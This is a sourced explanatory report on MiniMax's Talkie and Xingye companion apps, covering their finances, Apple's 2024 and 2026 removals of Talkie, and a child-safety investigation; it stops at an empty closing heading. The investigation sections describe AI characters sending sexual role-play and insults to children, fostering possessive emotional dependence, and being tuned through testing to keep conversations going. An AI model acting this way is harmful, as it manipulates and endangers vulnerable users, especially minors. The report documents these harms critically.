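# Talkie and Xingye: MiniMax's AI companion apps and their removals from app stores

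## What Talkie and Xingye are, and how they grew

Talkie and Xingye are AI companion apps made by MiniMax, an AI company in Shanghai. People use them for ongoing, often emotional or romantic, conversations with AI characters, each of which has a name, a picture, a personality and often a voice. MiniMax released Talkie for users outside China in June 2023 and Xingye in China that September. The two apps succeeded an earlier MiniMax app called Glow. Apple has removed Talkie from its App Store twice, in the United States in December 2024 and worldwide in November 2026.

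### MiniMax and the companies behind the apps

MiniMax builds foundation models, which are large general-purpose systems that generate text, speech, music and video. Yan Junjie, now chairman and chief executive, and Yun Yeyi founded the company, which began operating in early 2022. It earns money from businesses and developers who pay to use its models, and from a group of mostly consumer apps that it reports together as "AI-native products". The group includes Talkie, Xingye, the video generator Hailuo AI, an audio tool and an assistant.

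The company's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026. It raised HK$4.82 billion, and the stock nearly doubled on its first day, according to The Standard's *Chinas MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half*. Most of what outsiders know about the apps' finances comes from the prospectus MiniMax published in December 2025 for the listing. According to the prospectus, Yan and Yun control the company through shares that carry ten votes each, and Yan holds most of those shares.

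The parent company is in the Cayman Islands, and different companies operate the two apps. SUBSUP, a wholly owned subsidiary that MiniMax set up in Singapore in September 2022, operates Talkie and is listed as its seller in app stores.

Xingye's arrangement is more indirect, because China limits foreign ownership of many internet businesses to 50%. In June 2025 MiniMax transferred the domain names for Xingye and Hailuo, along with two software copyrights, to two Shanghai companies. Yan owns 99% of the first, which owns all of the second. The two companies hold the operating licences and handle upkeep, uploading and promotion, while MiniMax still develops and manages the underlying technology.

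### What happens in a session

MiniMax describes the two apps as one entertainment platform under two names, but the fullest outside accounts of how a session works concern Talkie.

A new user first enters an age, which nobody checks. Apple and Google both rated Talkie 18+ on their store pages, while the app itself turned away children under 14 or under 16, depending on the country, according to The Express Tribune's *Apple pulls MiniMax AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns* (2026), a Reuters report. Child-safety advocates have criticised the lack of age assurance, which means any method of checking or estimating a user's age beyond asking for it.

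The user then picks a character or writes one. According to *Talkie*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, a creator can set the character's appearance, profile and voice, in English or in other languages including French, Spanish, Polish, Indonesian and German. Some characters are original, while others imitate celebrities, politicians, religious figures or fictional heroes. Creators can share their characters for other users to talk to, so users rather than the company made much of the catalogue.

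After that, a language model writes the character's replies. In apps of this kind, a character is largely a text description of who it is and how it behaves. For every message, the software gives the model this description and the conversation so far, and the model writes what such a person would be likely to say next. The same model can play Santa Claus for one user and a jealous boyfriend for another, because only the description and the conversation differ. A character's behaviour therefore depends on both the user who wrote the description and the company that trained the model and decides what to filter. MiniMax's current model, M2-her, runs both apps, according to the company's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The company reports that M2-her ranked first in a test of conversations a hundred turns long, which is relevant because long conversations are what a companion app offers.

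Several features of the app make it easier to keep chatting than to stop. A reporter for the Herald Sun, an Australian newspaper, spent a month trying them out for *Inside the ‘AI playground’ where chatbots encourage children to act out abuse*. The app offered three ready-made replies to a character's message, so the user could continue with a tap. The character spoke aloud in an AI voice. When the reporter came back the next day, the character remembered the earlier chat and the story resumed where it had stopped.

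The reporter had registered as a 14-year-old, used the restricted "teenager mode", and decided to answer only with the app's suggested replies, so that the software was writing both sides of the conversation. The character, a teacher that another user had written, made the conversation sexual, and the suggested replies continued the scene. The reporter typed replies to get out of it, but the suggestions led straight back into it when the reporter returned to using them. This is one journalist's account and centres on one character, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

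People on Talkie can chat with other people as well as with characters, and eSafety notes that they earn rewards they can convert into virtual currency. MiniMax also sells credits that users can spend on virtual items in its apps.

Users of Talkie and Xingye average more than 70 minutes a day, according to company documents reviewed by investigative journalists and mentioned in Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026). The figure covers both apps together and isn't broken down by age or country. The average could include many people who use the apps for a few minutes and some who stay for hours.

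### How the apps earn money

MiniMax pays to run its model for every reply, so a free user who chats for an hour a day is an expense until somebody pays. In *Financial Information*, the prospectus chapter on its accounts, the company attributes more than 90% of its cost of sales to running the model.

Revenue comes from subscriptions, credits and advertising. Subscribers pay in advance, without refunds, for premium functions. In February 2024, access to all of Talkie's characters cost about $10 a month, according to Mozilla's consumer privacy review *Talkie Soulful AI* (2024). Other users buy credits for their accounts. Advertisers pay when a user views or clicks on an advertisement, some of it through a mediation platform, which offers an app's advertising space to many advertising networks at once.

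Advertising was the largest source of revenue, bringing in $14.6 million of the $19.5 million that MiniMax earned from Talkie and Xingye in 2024, or about three quarters. Subscriptions brought in $4.0 million and top-ups $0.9 million. MiniMax could therefore earn money from the time users spent in the app even if they never paid. In the first nine months of 2025, advertising's share fell to about 60%, while subscriptions brought in $6.6 million of $18.8 million.

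Much of the advertising money probably came through a single customer. MiniMax's largest customer in 2024, which the prospectus summary does not name, accounted for $9.4 million in revenue. MiniMax earned only $8.7 million from all its enterprise services that year, so the customer must have been buying something else, and advertising on Talkie and Xingye is the only other source of revenue large enough. If all of the $9.4 million was for advertising, this customer supplied nearly two thirds of the apps' advertising revenue.

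Few users pay anything. About 585,500 people paid for something on Talkie or Xingye in 2024, and they spent an average of $8 each over the year, less than the price Mozilla saw for a one-month subscription. In the first nine months of 2025, the number of paying users rose to 1.39 million, while their average spending fell to $5.

### Two sets of figures that reports confuse

The number that circulates most widely for the apps is 27.6 million monthly active users, and secondary reports give it both for Talkie and Xingye and for all of MiniMax's AI-native products. Only the second is right. The prospectus keeps the two apart:

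| | 2023 | 2024 | January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, Talkie and Xingye | $0.8m | $19.5m | $18.8m |
| Revenue, all AI-native products | $0.8m | $21.8m | $38.0m |
| Talkie and Xingye as a share of MiniMax's total revenue | 21.9% | 63.7% | 35.1% |
| Average monthly active users, Talkie and Xingye | 2.9m | 14.7m | 20.1m |
| Average monthly active users, all AI-native products | 3.1m | 19.1m | 27.6m |

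Talkie and Xingye had almost all of the group's users in 2023, so the distinction hardly mattered. By 2025 the larger figure included 5.6 million monthly users of Hailuo AI and about 2 million of the assistant and the audio tool.

The 20.1 million figure counts devices and accounts rather than people. MiniMax counts each device on which someone did at least one thing in its apps during the month, and each account that logged in to its websites, so someone who uses an app on both a phone and a tablet counts twice.

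With the right figures it is easy to work out what a user was worth. For 2024:

$19.46 million ÷ 14.69 million monthly users ≈ $1.32 per monthly user for the year

The $1.32 works out to 11 cents a month. About 99 cents of it came from advertising and 33 cents from users' payments. In the first nine months of 2025, Hailuo AI earned about $3.09 per monthly user, compared with 94 cents for Talkie and Xingye. Dividing the companion apps' 2025 revenue by 27.6 million gives 68 cents, which is more than a quarter too low.

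### Growth, and where it seems to have stopped

Talkie grew quickly in its first full year. According to the encyclopedia article *MiniMax Group*, The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024 that Talkie was among the most-downloaded free entertainment apps in the United States and had about 11 million monthly active users. Its characters at the time included imitations of Donald Trump, Taylor Swift, Elon Musk and LeBron James.

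MiniMax spent $87.0 million on selling and distribution in 2024, nearly three times its revenue of $30.5 million, according to its annual report. That sum covers all the company's products, but Talkie and Xingye accounted for 85.6 million of the 104.2 million new users its AI-native products gained that year (for apps, a "user" is a newly activated device). Most of them did not stay; by September 2025 the two apps had reached 147.1 million devices and accounts in total, about seven times the number active in an average month.

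In 2025 the company cut selling and distribution expenses to $51.9 million and said its consumer products were growing mainly organically and through referrals. But user numbers for Talkie and Xingye seem to have levelled off, based on figures in the prospectus. The apps averaged 12.4 million monthly users over the first nine months of 2024 and 14.7 million over the full year. If these are simple averages of the monthly counts, the average for the last three months of 2024 was about 21.6 million. The average for January to September 2025 was slightly lower, at 20.1 million. New users also fell, from 55.1 million in the first nine months of 2024 to 51.0 million in the same months of 2025.

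Revenue flattened at about the same time. The apps earned $5.9 million in the last quarter of 2024 and then averaged $6.25 million a quarter. The change came close to both Talkie's removal from the US App Store in December 2024 and the cut in marketing, and their effects can't be separated using these figures. The figures also combine revenue from Talkie and Xingye.

The only figure for Talkie's monthly active users in 2026 is an outside estimate. Unique, a Chinese research firm, put the number at roughly 11 million across the app and website in October 2026, according to The Express Tribune. That matches the 11 million of July 2024, but it doesn't establish that usage stayed flat, because research firms and companies count monthly users differently and the number could have risen and fallen in between. The estimate is also consistent with the 20.1 million in the prospectus, which includes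 Xingye. Another research firm, Sensor Tower, found Talkie particularly popular in the United States, the Philippines and Mexico. Prokerala reported that Talkie had passed 50 million downloads on Google Play, Android's app store, by November 2026, but that is a cumulative total and a poor measure of how many people still open the app.

### From main business to an unreported part of it

Talkie and Xingye supplied 63.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2024. Their share fell to 35.1% in the first nine months of 2025, even though their revenue was 39% higher than in the same months of 2024, because the rest of the business grew faster. Hailuo AI's revenue went from nothing to $17.5 million in those nine months, almost as much as the two companion apps together, and enterprise revenue more than doubled.

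Separate figures for Talkie and Xingye end in September 2025. The revenue table in the annual report for 2025 has only one line for all AI-native products, $53.1 million or 67.2% of the total. The two apps had earned $18.8 million by the end of September, and all the AI-native products together added about $15.1 million in the last quarter, so the apps' share of the year's revenue was between 24% and 43%. If they kept up their earlier pace, it was about 32%.

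Enterprise products overtook the consumer apps in 2026. MiniMax's revenue for the first half of the year was $116.6 million, more than in the whole of 2025. Businesses and developers supplied 63.4% of it, up from 30.3% a year earlier, according to MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The AI-native products, which include Talkie, Xingye and Hailuo AI, made up the other 36.6%. If Talkie and Xingye still brought in about half of that, as in 2025, their share of total revenue was about 18%. That estimate is probably too high, since Hailuo AI was growing much faster when MiniMax stopped reporting revenue by product. MiniMax names Hailuo AI when it explains the growth of its consumer products, and leaves the companion apps under "other".

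The apps' revenue may not have fallen in dollars. Revenue from all AI-native products doubled to $42.6 million, and some of the increase may have come from Talkie and Xingye. But when Apple removed Talkie worldwide that November, MiniMax had published no revenue figures for the apps covering any period after September 2025.

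## The December 2024 removal from the US App Store and the return in 2025

Talkie disappeared from Apple's US App Store in mid-December 2024. It returned in 2025 under a new name, with a description that no longer mentioned companions. Talkie's team blamed "technical reasons" at the time. Later accounts attributed the removal to objectionable user content, and some commentators blamed the app's Chinese ownership. The evidence is strongest for user content, and part of it comes from MiniMax.

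### The disappearance

The fullest report from the time is *Chinese-owned Character.ai rival vanishes from US App Store*, by Wency Chen of the South China Morning Post. Talkie had been missing for about six days when MiniMax declined to comment on Friday 20 December, so it disappeared around 14 December. *MiniMax Ownership of Talkie Lab App*, an AI-written web page, gives 17 December, but the earlier date is more reliable because Chen was reporting that same week.

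Google Play still offered Talkie, and the Android version received an update on Thursday 19 December. Americans who had already installed the app from Apple's store could keep using it. When an app is removed from a store, new users normally can't download it and existing users stop getting updates, but the copies on people's phones still connect to the company's servers.

When other people asked about the removal, Talkie's team told them it would "get it fixed soon for you", without saying when. Talkie's TikTok account, which had 29,800 followers and usually posted every day, published nothing that week.

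Apple may have removed the app from other storefronts too. In a September 2025 article for the Chinese technology site TMTPost, zhangxinyue (2025) wrote that Talkie had left app stores in Japan as well as the United States for regulatory reasons. Chen mentions only the United States, so the only source for the claim about Japan is an article published nine months after the US removal. The Australian regulator eSafety lists only an Android app in its guide to Talkie. Either the Apple version was missing in Australia when eSafety wrote the guide, or eSafety didn't connect the renamed app with the old one.

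### The return as "Talkie Lab"

The app that Mozilla reviewed in February 2024 was called "Talkie Soulful AI", and its marketing invited people to "craft your AI buddy from scratch" and to "create cherished memories". Its successor was "Talkie Lab - AI Playground", with the subtitle "Assistant, Video, Audio, Image". *Talkie Lab*, the listing in Apple's App Store, still named SUBSUP as the seller but now advertised a place to try AI models "from leading developers", with tools for productivity, sound and images. It didn't mention companions or role-play.

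The description mentions MiniMax only as the maker of Text-01, one of the models on offer, alongside DeepSeek-V3 from another Chinese company. A reader could not tell from it that MiniMax owns the seller.

Prokerala dates the new version to 2025 without giving a month. The app's description presents Text-01 as the latest technology, so the text was probably written between that model's release in January 2025 and the release of its successor, M1, in June. That would put the return in the first half of 2025, at least a month after the removal. The return date is less certain than the date of the text, because the app could have gone on sale with a different description.

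The app itself had changed much less than its description. Users could still pay $9.99 for a month, about what Mozilla saw in 2024, or $24.99 for a month of "Talkie+ Pro". "Talkie Gems" cost between $1.99 and $19.99. Apple's notes on the app included "Messaging and Chat" and "Loot Boxes", which are purchases with randomised contents. By June 2026 the app had 46,000 ratings, averaging 4.7 out of 5.

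The new version still had the characters too. The Herald Sun article on Talkie, as excerpted by the Australian Psychological Society, describes an app in which users could talk to Santa, Elsa and Spider-Man. It says the app was marketed as an "AI playground", a phrase that comes from the new version's marketing. A primary school teacher told the paper about a boy in grade five who came to school distraught because his mother had deleted Talkie from his iPad, and with it "his girlfriend". He may have been using an old copy of the app.

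SUBSUP kept changing Talkie's description in Apple's App Store. In March 2026 the description still included the phrase "interactive storytelling", which was about as close as it came to saying what people used the app for. By June SUBSUP had replaced the phrase with "content generation". In the June version SUBSUP also promised "content moderation and safety controls" but didn't describe any.

### What the removal cost MiniMax

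The US storefront was probably the most valuable one Talkie had. More than half of its active users were in the United States in mid-2024, according to Chinascope's *Talkie: Another Chinese Chat App Making Waves in the U.S. Market*, a summary of an article in the Epoch Times. Since existing users kept their copies, the damage should have shown up first as fewer new users. The figures that MiniMax published for its share listing allow a rough check. They cover Talkie and Xingye together, and the table turns them into averages per quarter:

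| Talkie and Xingye, per quarter | Jan–Sep 2024 | Oct–Dec 2024 | Jan–Sep 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New users | 18.4m | 30.5m | 17.0m |
| Advertising revenue | $3.3m | $4.7m | $3.7m |
| Subscription revenue | $1.0m | $1.0m | $2.2m |

New users fell by 44% after the quarter in which Talkie was removed, and advertising revenue fell by about a fifth. These declines are consistent with MiniMax losing new American iPhone users, whom advertisers pay well to reach, but they could also have other explanations. The last quarter of 2024 was unusually good, and the later figures are close to those from before it. The marketing cuts of 2025 would also have reduced new users. Subscription revenue more than doubled, so the removal didn't stop the apps from earning more from paying users.

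### A technical fault

The technical explanation came from Talkie's own team, which gives it some weight. Developers can take their own apps off sale, and a serious bug in the iPhone version would be a reason to remove it while leaving the Android version available.

A simple technical fault fits poorly with the other evidence. A bug that an update could fix doesn't usually require a new name and description. MiniMax also declined to comment to Chen, though it could have confirmed a harmless fault in one sentence. "Technical reasons" could also loosely describe changes that Apple had demanded, in which case the phrase would be true but users would learn almost nothing from it.

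MiniMax later described the event differently to investors. In its prospectus, it warned that "adverse user behaviours" could bring closer scrutiny from platform operators and lead to "takedowns, suspensions, distribution restrictions" or age limits. It then mentioned "the temporary removal of the Talkie app" from Apple's store and referred readers to a separate warning about its dependence on the iOS App Store and Google Play. Mentioning the removal in this context suggests that a bug was not the cause.

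### Objectionable content from users

Prokerala reported in November 2026 that Apple had removed Talkie in 2024 over objectionable content made by the app's users, in this case mostly characters. The report came nearly two years after that removal and doesn't attribute the explanation to anyone. It does attribute to Apple a reason for the worldwide removal of November 2026, sexual content, but Apple's statement about that removal isn't evidence about the first. Neither Chen nor Prokerala quotes Apple on why Talkie disappeared in 2024.

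Apple's published rules for developers, the App Review Guidelines, would have given it grounds. Guideline 1.1.4 bans overtly sexual or pornographic material. Guideline 1.2 deals with user-generated content, and requires an app that carries it to have:

- a way to filter objectionable material before users post it
- a way to report offensive content, with timely responses
- a way to block abusive users
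- published contact details for the developer

Apple can remove an app without notice if people end up using it mainly for pornography. It makes a narrow exception for incidental adult content from a web-based service, as long as the app hides it by default and users have to turn it on through the website. eSafety found that Talkie's character search had filters for "not safe for work" material, which would meet Apple's rule only if they hid that material by default.

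Rules of this kind fit companion apps poorly. A filter on what users post can catch a character with an explicit description, but it can't catch sexual messages from an innocent-looking character forty messages into a chat, because the company's own model writes them. The ban on sexual material still applies to those messages, but Apple's reviewers would have to hold the conversation to see them.

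People had complained about Talkie's content before December 2024. Mozilla wrote in February that it had found "some pretty sketchy content" on the app. *Talkie App ban*, a January 2025 commentary in the Sri Lankan newspaper Daily Mirror, relays harsher claims from an article on the website Toolify.ai. According to that article, visitors could easily find role-play scenarios involving children, the limits on non-subscribers were easy to get around, and the app offered more underage characters to people who had already chatted with some. These allegations are serious, but the Daily Mirror reports them second-hand, without examples or a repeatable test.

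Apple handled a similar removal in October 2025, when it took down Tea, an app on which women share warnings about men they have dated, and a copycat called TeaOnHer. Apple told 404 Media that the apps had failed its requirements on content moderation and privacy and had drawn too many complaints, according to *Apple Removes Women Dating Safety App from the App Store*. Particle.news' *Apple Pulls Tea and TeaOnHer From App Store* reports that Apple cited guideline 1.2 among others and said the developers hadn't fixed the problems it had pointed out to them. Both apps stayed on Google Play, which enforces its own rules, so Talkie's presence there in December 2024 isn't evidence against a content problem. The Tea case also shows that Apple sometimes gives its reasons for a removal.

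That same month, Apple and Google both removed Bigo Live, a livestreaming app owned by the Chinese company Joyy, after an investigation into child abuse, according to Hunterbrook's *App Responsible For 89% of Joyy ($YY) Revenue Removed By Apple*. No evidence connects this removal to Talkie's, and Google's different treatment of Talkie suggests that the cases differed.

User content is the most likely explanation, mainly because of where MiniMax put the removal in its own list of risks. It is not known which content was involved or whether Apple warned the company first, and it is hard to say what MiniMax changed to get back in. A new description wouldn't have solved a content problem. The guidelines also require a description to reflect an app's core experience accurately, and SUBSUP's text would have led readers to expect something closer to ChatGPT.

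### Chinese ownership

Talkie's ownership attracted attention months before the removal, while the US government was trying to force the sale of TikTok, another app with a Chinese parent. Chinascope compared the two in August 2024, saying that both were popular with young Americans and that Talkie presented itself as a Singapore startup while its "true parent company" was MiniMax in Shanghai. The article originated in The Epoch Times, a newspaper founded by Falun Gong practitioners that strongly opposes the Chinese Communist Party, but MiniMax's prospectus confirms the ownership facts.

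The Daily Mirror went much further, relaying allegations that the Communist Party had backed Talkie's expansion into Western markets and that the app was part of an "unrestricted war against the West". The only named person it quoted on this was Tang Jingyuan, a commentator on Chinese affairs, who believed that the regime's influence had been instrumental in Talkie's rise. Neither Tang nor the newspaper cited any documents, payments or witnesses. The newspaper also stated that privacy, national security and content moderation were the main reasons for the removal, but then said that MiniMax had given no explanation and people could only speculate.

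MiniMax's heavy marketing spending in 2024 and its commercial reasons to look abroad are enough to explain Talkie's rise, though they don't rule out state influence. The Star's *Chinese AI social media apps see demand rise in overseas markets* (2024) found that Talkie had been among the top six entertainment apps in Apple's US store since 20 May, while Xingye moved between 8th and 29th place in the social networking category in China. The month before, Yan Junjie, MiniMax's chief executive, had said there was "more free competition" in many foreign markets.

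The worry about data is better founded. Chinese law obliges organisations to cooperate with state intelligence work, and people tell companion apps things they wouldn't tell anyone else. Mozilla attached its privacy warning to Talkie and said that trusting the app with personal information was "probably not a good idea at all". Mozilla was judging how the app treats personal data, which would be a problem under any owner. In the privacy section of the Talkie Lab listing, SUBSUP declared only one type of data, identifiers, and said it might use them to track people across other companies' apps and websites. It didn't mention conversations, even though Talkie's characters remember earlier chats. Developers fill in these sections themselves, so the listing doesn't establish what SUBSUP actually collects.

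Neither Chinascope nor the Daily Mirror reports any sign that Talkie's conversations reached Chinese officials. The risk comes from the law and the ownership structure, and it would exist even if nobody had ever asked MiniMax for anything.

Chinese ownership does not explain the removal, because Apple let Talkie back in with the same seller and the same parent company. By contrast, Apple and Google both removed TikTok from their US stores in January 2025, when the law requiring its sale took effect, and Apple publicly cited that law.

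MiniMax has said little publicly about these events. It declined to comment in December 2024. In its prospectus, it listed "protectionist or national security policies" as a general risk of doing business abroad, but mentioned Talkie's removal in connection with misuse by users.

### What US officials did about companion apps

The main US measures on companion apps in 2025 concerned children and vulnerable users, not China. In September, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. MiniMax did not receive an order, although Talkie had competed closely with Character Technologies' Character.AI for American downloads.

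New York and California passed laws that apply to companion apps regardless of who owns them. New York's took effect in November 2025 and requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a person. California's law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It has similar requirements and adds protections for minors, including measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child to engage in sexual conduct. It also lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An operator in Singapore has to comply if it offers its app to Californians.

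None of these measures named Talkie. Prokerala and The Express Tribune also mentioned no US government action against the app in their reports on its second removal, though those reports are short and may not cover everything. The Express Tribune mentioned several US lawsuits over inappropriate interactions between chatbots and minors, all against Character.AI. MiniMax noted in its prospectus that users' families and others had sued "certain AI companies" over self-harm and suicide, and described such claims as a possible future risk to itself. The large US lawsuit it disclosed, which Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery filed in September 2025, was about copyrighted characters in videos from Hailuo AI.

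California's law also has a gap, because its special protections for minors apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor. Talkie relied on a self-declared age, so if a 12-year-old entered an adult's birth year, SUBSUP would not know that the user was a minor.

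## The 2026 investigation and Apple's worldwide removal

In November 2026 Apple removed Talkie from its App Store in every country where it was available. Journalists from ABC News in Australia and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in Britain had contacted Apple about sexual and abusive messages that Talkie's characters sent to children. They published their joint investigation on 25 November. Much of what they described had come up in Australia months earlier.

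### Earlier warnings in Australia

The Herald Sun, whose reporter tested the app around the start of 2026, also collected accounts from people in the state of Victoria. Teachers and experts there had noticed more young people using companion apps, some for up to five hours a day. The paper also found reports of Talkie users as young as 11. One mother said a character had made sexual suggestions to her 13-year-old daughter and proposed that the girl upload pictures of herself. SUBSUP did not answer the paper's questions about its safeguards.

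The reporter's own test in "teenager mode" is stronger evidence than these second-hand reports. When the reporter reminded the teacher character that the student was 14, it replied "I know". The role-play went ahead even though the software had the user's age from both the account and the conversation.

Julie Inman Grant, Australia's eSafety Commissioner, told the paper that the regulator was investigating how children as young as 10 used companion apps. She said many of the apps were free and "advertised on mainstream services", and that "excessive, sexualised engagement" with them could interfere with children's social and emotional development. In October 2025 the Commissioner had sent legal notices to four other AI services, but not to Talkie, demanding to know how they protected children from sexually explicit material and content about self-harm.

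The regulator, eSafety, warned in a guide to Talkie for parents that young people could come across content unsuitable for their age and that chatbots may say harmful or inaccurate things. The guide's entries "are not reviews, endorsements or assessments", so the warning isn't a finding that Talkie broke any rule.

Australian industry codes due to take effect in March 2026 would require AI chatbots to use age assurance to keep children away from restricted content. Eight months later, The Express Tribune reported that Talkie still let users state their own age. It is not known whether the Commissioner had asked SUBSUP to comply with the codes.

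### What parents reported

According to Prokerala, the investigators gathered accounts from parents in Australia and the United States who had found sexually inappropriate or verbally abusive conversations between their children and Talkie characters. *苹果紧急出手，超5000万下载量的AI聊天软件，竟把12岁女孩骂哭了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 雷科技, retells two of the cases in detail. Its title refers to a 12-year-old girl whom the app insulted until she cried.

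The girl's mother, Steph, found the conversation on her daughter's phone on New Year's Eve 2024. The girl had asked a character called Max for the worst things it could say, and it told her she was useless and would never amount to anything. When she wrote that it had made her cry, Max apologised, told her she was beautiful and said she belonged to it. Steph thought the exchange resembled an emotionally abusive relationship. Her daughter described herself as almost addicted to apps like Talkie.

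The girl asked for the insults, and models built for role-play tend to go along with such requests. Her request doesn't explain why Max became possessive and drew her closer after she told it she was upset.

The second case is from the same month. An American mother, whom the journalists call Katie, learned from her 10-year-old daughter that the girl and her 13-year-old sister had been using Talkie on a spare phone and deleting the app after each session. The older girl said she took part in sexual role-play with characters every day. When Katie took the older girl's phone away, the girl was distraught and called the app her only emotional support. Katie contacted about 20 therapists, looking for one who understood emotional dependence on AI, and also spoke to a lawyer.

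雷科技 notes that Talkie's rules prohibit its characters from harassing, bullying or humiliating minors and from producing explicit sexual content. The ban on explicit content applies whatever the user's age, but the ban on humiliating minors is hard to enforce in an app that doesn't identify which of its users are minors.

Both cases were almost two years old when the investigation came out. Apple removed Talkie from its US store in the same month the mothers made their discoveries, and MiniMax has since changed the app and the model behind it. The two accounts are therefore evidence about Talkie in late 2024. The Herald Sun's test, about a year later, is better evidence that the problem continued after the app returned to the store.

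### The company documents and the code

The journalists also obtained documents as evidence of what MiniMax wanted its characters to do. Faisal (2026) summarises them in *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation*. In one passage, MiniMax said it aimed to "continuously deepen emotional bonds" with users. It also told its engineers to penalise chatbots that couldn't keep a conversation going in testing.

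The instruction to engineers matters more than the statement of aims. When a company compares versions of a model, it scores each one and usually releases the one that scores best. If a version loses points whenever a conversation dies out, the winner will be good at keeping conversations going, for instance by ending its replies with a question or by becoming more affectionate when the user seems about to leave. This can happen without any written instruction to keep children talking. But a dull companion is also a bad product for adults, so the penalty alone isn't evidence that MiniMax meant to hook children. It is not known how much weight the penalty carried against any safety tests.

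Faisal describes the material as internal but doesn't name the documents, so it isn't clear whether any of it came from MiniMax's prospectus. The line about emotional bonds could easily have appeared there, since companies tell investors that their customers are loyal. It would be weaker evidence in a prospectus than in a memo to the people building the model. The instruction about scoring chatbots in tests sounds more like it came from a working document.

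Some of the evidence was in code that MiniMax had posted publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. The code included instructions for characters to stay in role and to be "close, protective, and possessive". Max behaved similarly towards Steph's daughter, but that doesn't establish that the code caused the messages. Companies often publish sample code that differs from what runs in their products, and the user who created Max could have described the character as possessive. Still, the code shows that MiniMax considered possessiveness a suitable trait for a companion.

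### Whether MiniMax trained its models on the conversations

Talkie's FAQ stated that users' conversations with characters were private. The journalists found several signs that MiniMax might have used such conversations to train its models. Two patents held by its subsidiaries describe methods for training models on conversations like Talkie's, and the company's presentations indicate that it trains models on its data. Two businesses that work closely with MiniMax, Together AI and AI/ML API, had stated publicly that its models were trained on Talkie conversations. When ABC asked about this, both denied it and deleted the statements.

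None of this is proof, because companies patent many methods they never use, and the two partners may have been repeating a sales pitch without knowing where the data came from. The only assurance to the contrary comes from Canva, the Australian design company that owns Leonardo.ai, which offers MiniMax's H3 video model. Canva said MiniMax had confirmed that these models "were not trained on Talkie conversations". The assurance originated with MiniMax and covers only video models, which have much less use for chat logs than the language models that write characters' replies.

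OpenRouter, a service through which developers use many companies' models, had already removed a "zero data retention" label from MiniMax, according to Caixin's *MiniMax聊天应用因“色情内容”遭苹果下架* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on Talkie's removal. The label is a promise to developers, so its removal is little evidence of what happened to Talkie users' chats.

### How many children used Talkie

Two estimates of how many children used the app are both much higher than the "thousands" in some news reports. According to Faisal, about 50,000 Australian children aged 10 to 17 had used Talkie, based on a survey by the country's eSafety Commissioner. That is roughly 2% of the approximately 2.6 million children of those ages in Australia. Almost one in ten had used an AI companion of any kind, so about a fifth of those children had tried Talkie.

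The figure is higher in the UK, where about 3% of children aged 8 to 14 visited Talkie in a single month, according to research by the communications regulator Ofcom, cited by 雷科技. That would be more than 150,000 children, most of them too young for Talkie even under its own terms, though it may include children who opened the website once and left. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published the day before the Talkie investigation, reports that eight in ten British children now use chatbots of any kind. Ofcom also found that children and adults turn to chatbots for companionship.

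Neither these user counts nor the parents' accounts show how many children received sexual or abusive messages. Journalists look for families with something to report, and a parent whose child chatted with Santa for a week and got bored has no reason to contact them. Parents also know only what they discover. Katie's daughters hid their use from her, and she learned of it only when one of them confessed. The reported cases could therefore represent a small share of child users or a large one.

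It is also hard to tell how much of the children's distress Talkie caused. A lonely 13-year-old may spend hours talking to a character because she is already unhappy, and that may make her unhappier. The chat logs are solid evidence of the messages the children received, which no child should have been sent, whatever her state of mind.

To measure how often this happens, an independent researcher could register a few hundred accounts at different ages, hold the same scripted conversations with randomly selected characters, and count how many turned sexual or abusive. Nobody appears to have published such a test of Talkie. Mozilla reviewed the app in February 2024, but mainly for privacy, and the Herald Sun's test involved one reporter using one account.

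### Age ratings and age checks

Talkie had different age ratings at the same time. Apple rated it 18+, and The Express Tribune and Prokerala reported that Google did too. But *Apple Pulls Talkie From the App Store* (Kowalski, 28 November 2026) reported that the US version of Google Play rated it "Teen".

Both accounts of Google's rating are probably right. Developers fill in a questionnaire about their app's content, and Google Play shows a rating from a different body in each region. The American body, the Entertainment Software Rating Board, uses "Teen" for ages 13 and up and "Mature 17+" for most adult material, while the top European category is 18. A reporter in London could therefore see 18 while a reporter in Chicago saw "Teen". If Kowalski is right, the lower rating applied in the country where Talkie was especially popular.

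| Where the age appeared | Minimum age | What enforced it |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's App Store | 18+ | Parental controls, if a parent had set them |
| Google Play, outside the US | 18+ in at least some countries | Parental controls, if a parent had set them |
| Google Play in the US, according to Kowalski | Teen (13+) | Parental controls, if a parent had set them |
| Talkie's sign-up | 14 or 16, depending on the country | Nothing beyond the age the user gave |

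In most countries a store rating works mainly through parental controls. If a parent has set a child's phone to block 18+ apps, the child can't download Talkie, but without that setting the rating doesn't prevent the download. In the United States, an Android phone set to allow apps for 13-year-olds would have allowed Talkie. Controls on one phone also don't apply to a second one, like the phone Katie's daughters used.

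SUBSUP set its own minimum age for sign-up, and sources disagree on what it was in Australia. The Herald Sun reporter signed up as a 14-year-old, while eSafety lists a minimum of 16 "according to Talkie". SUBSUP may have changed the limit between the reporter's test and eSafety's guide. The limit made little practical difference, because a child could choose "18 or older" at sign-up and skip teenager mode. Faisal writes that Talkie required age verification, but this probably refers to the sign-up question, since Reuters and the Herald Sun both describe users giving their own age.

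Talkie's website has no app store rating. A child could type in the address, or search for a phrase like "AI character chat", and start talking without downloading anything. The American law firm Gibbs Mura makes this point on a page seeking clients for lawsuits over Talkie. The firm has an interest in making the app look easy for children to reach, but anyone with a browser could check the claim.

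SUBSUP also contradicted itself by listing the app in Apple's store as 18+ and then building a mode for users as young as 14. It can hardly argue that it never expected children. A parent who saw the 18+ label would reasonably assume that teenagers could not use the app.

Proper age checks would have kept many children out, though Lisa Given, a professor at RMIT University in Melbourne, told the Herald Sun that age assurance technologies have "limitations". Age checks would not have fixed teenager mode, because the problem there was what the model wrote.

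### When Talkie left the App Store

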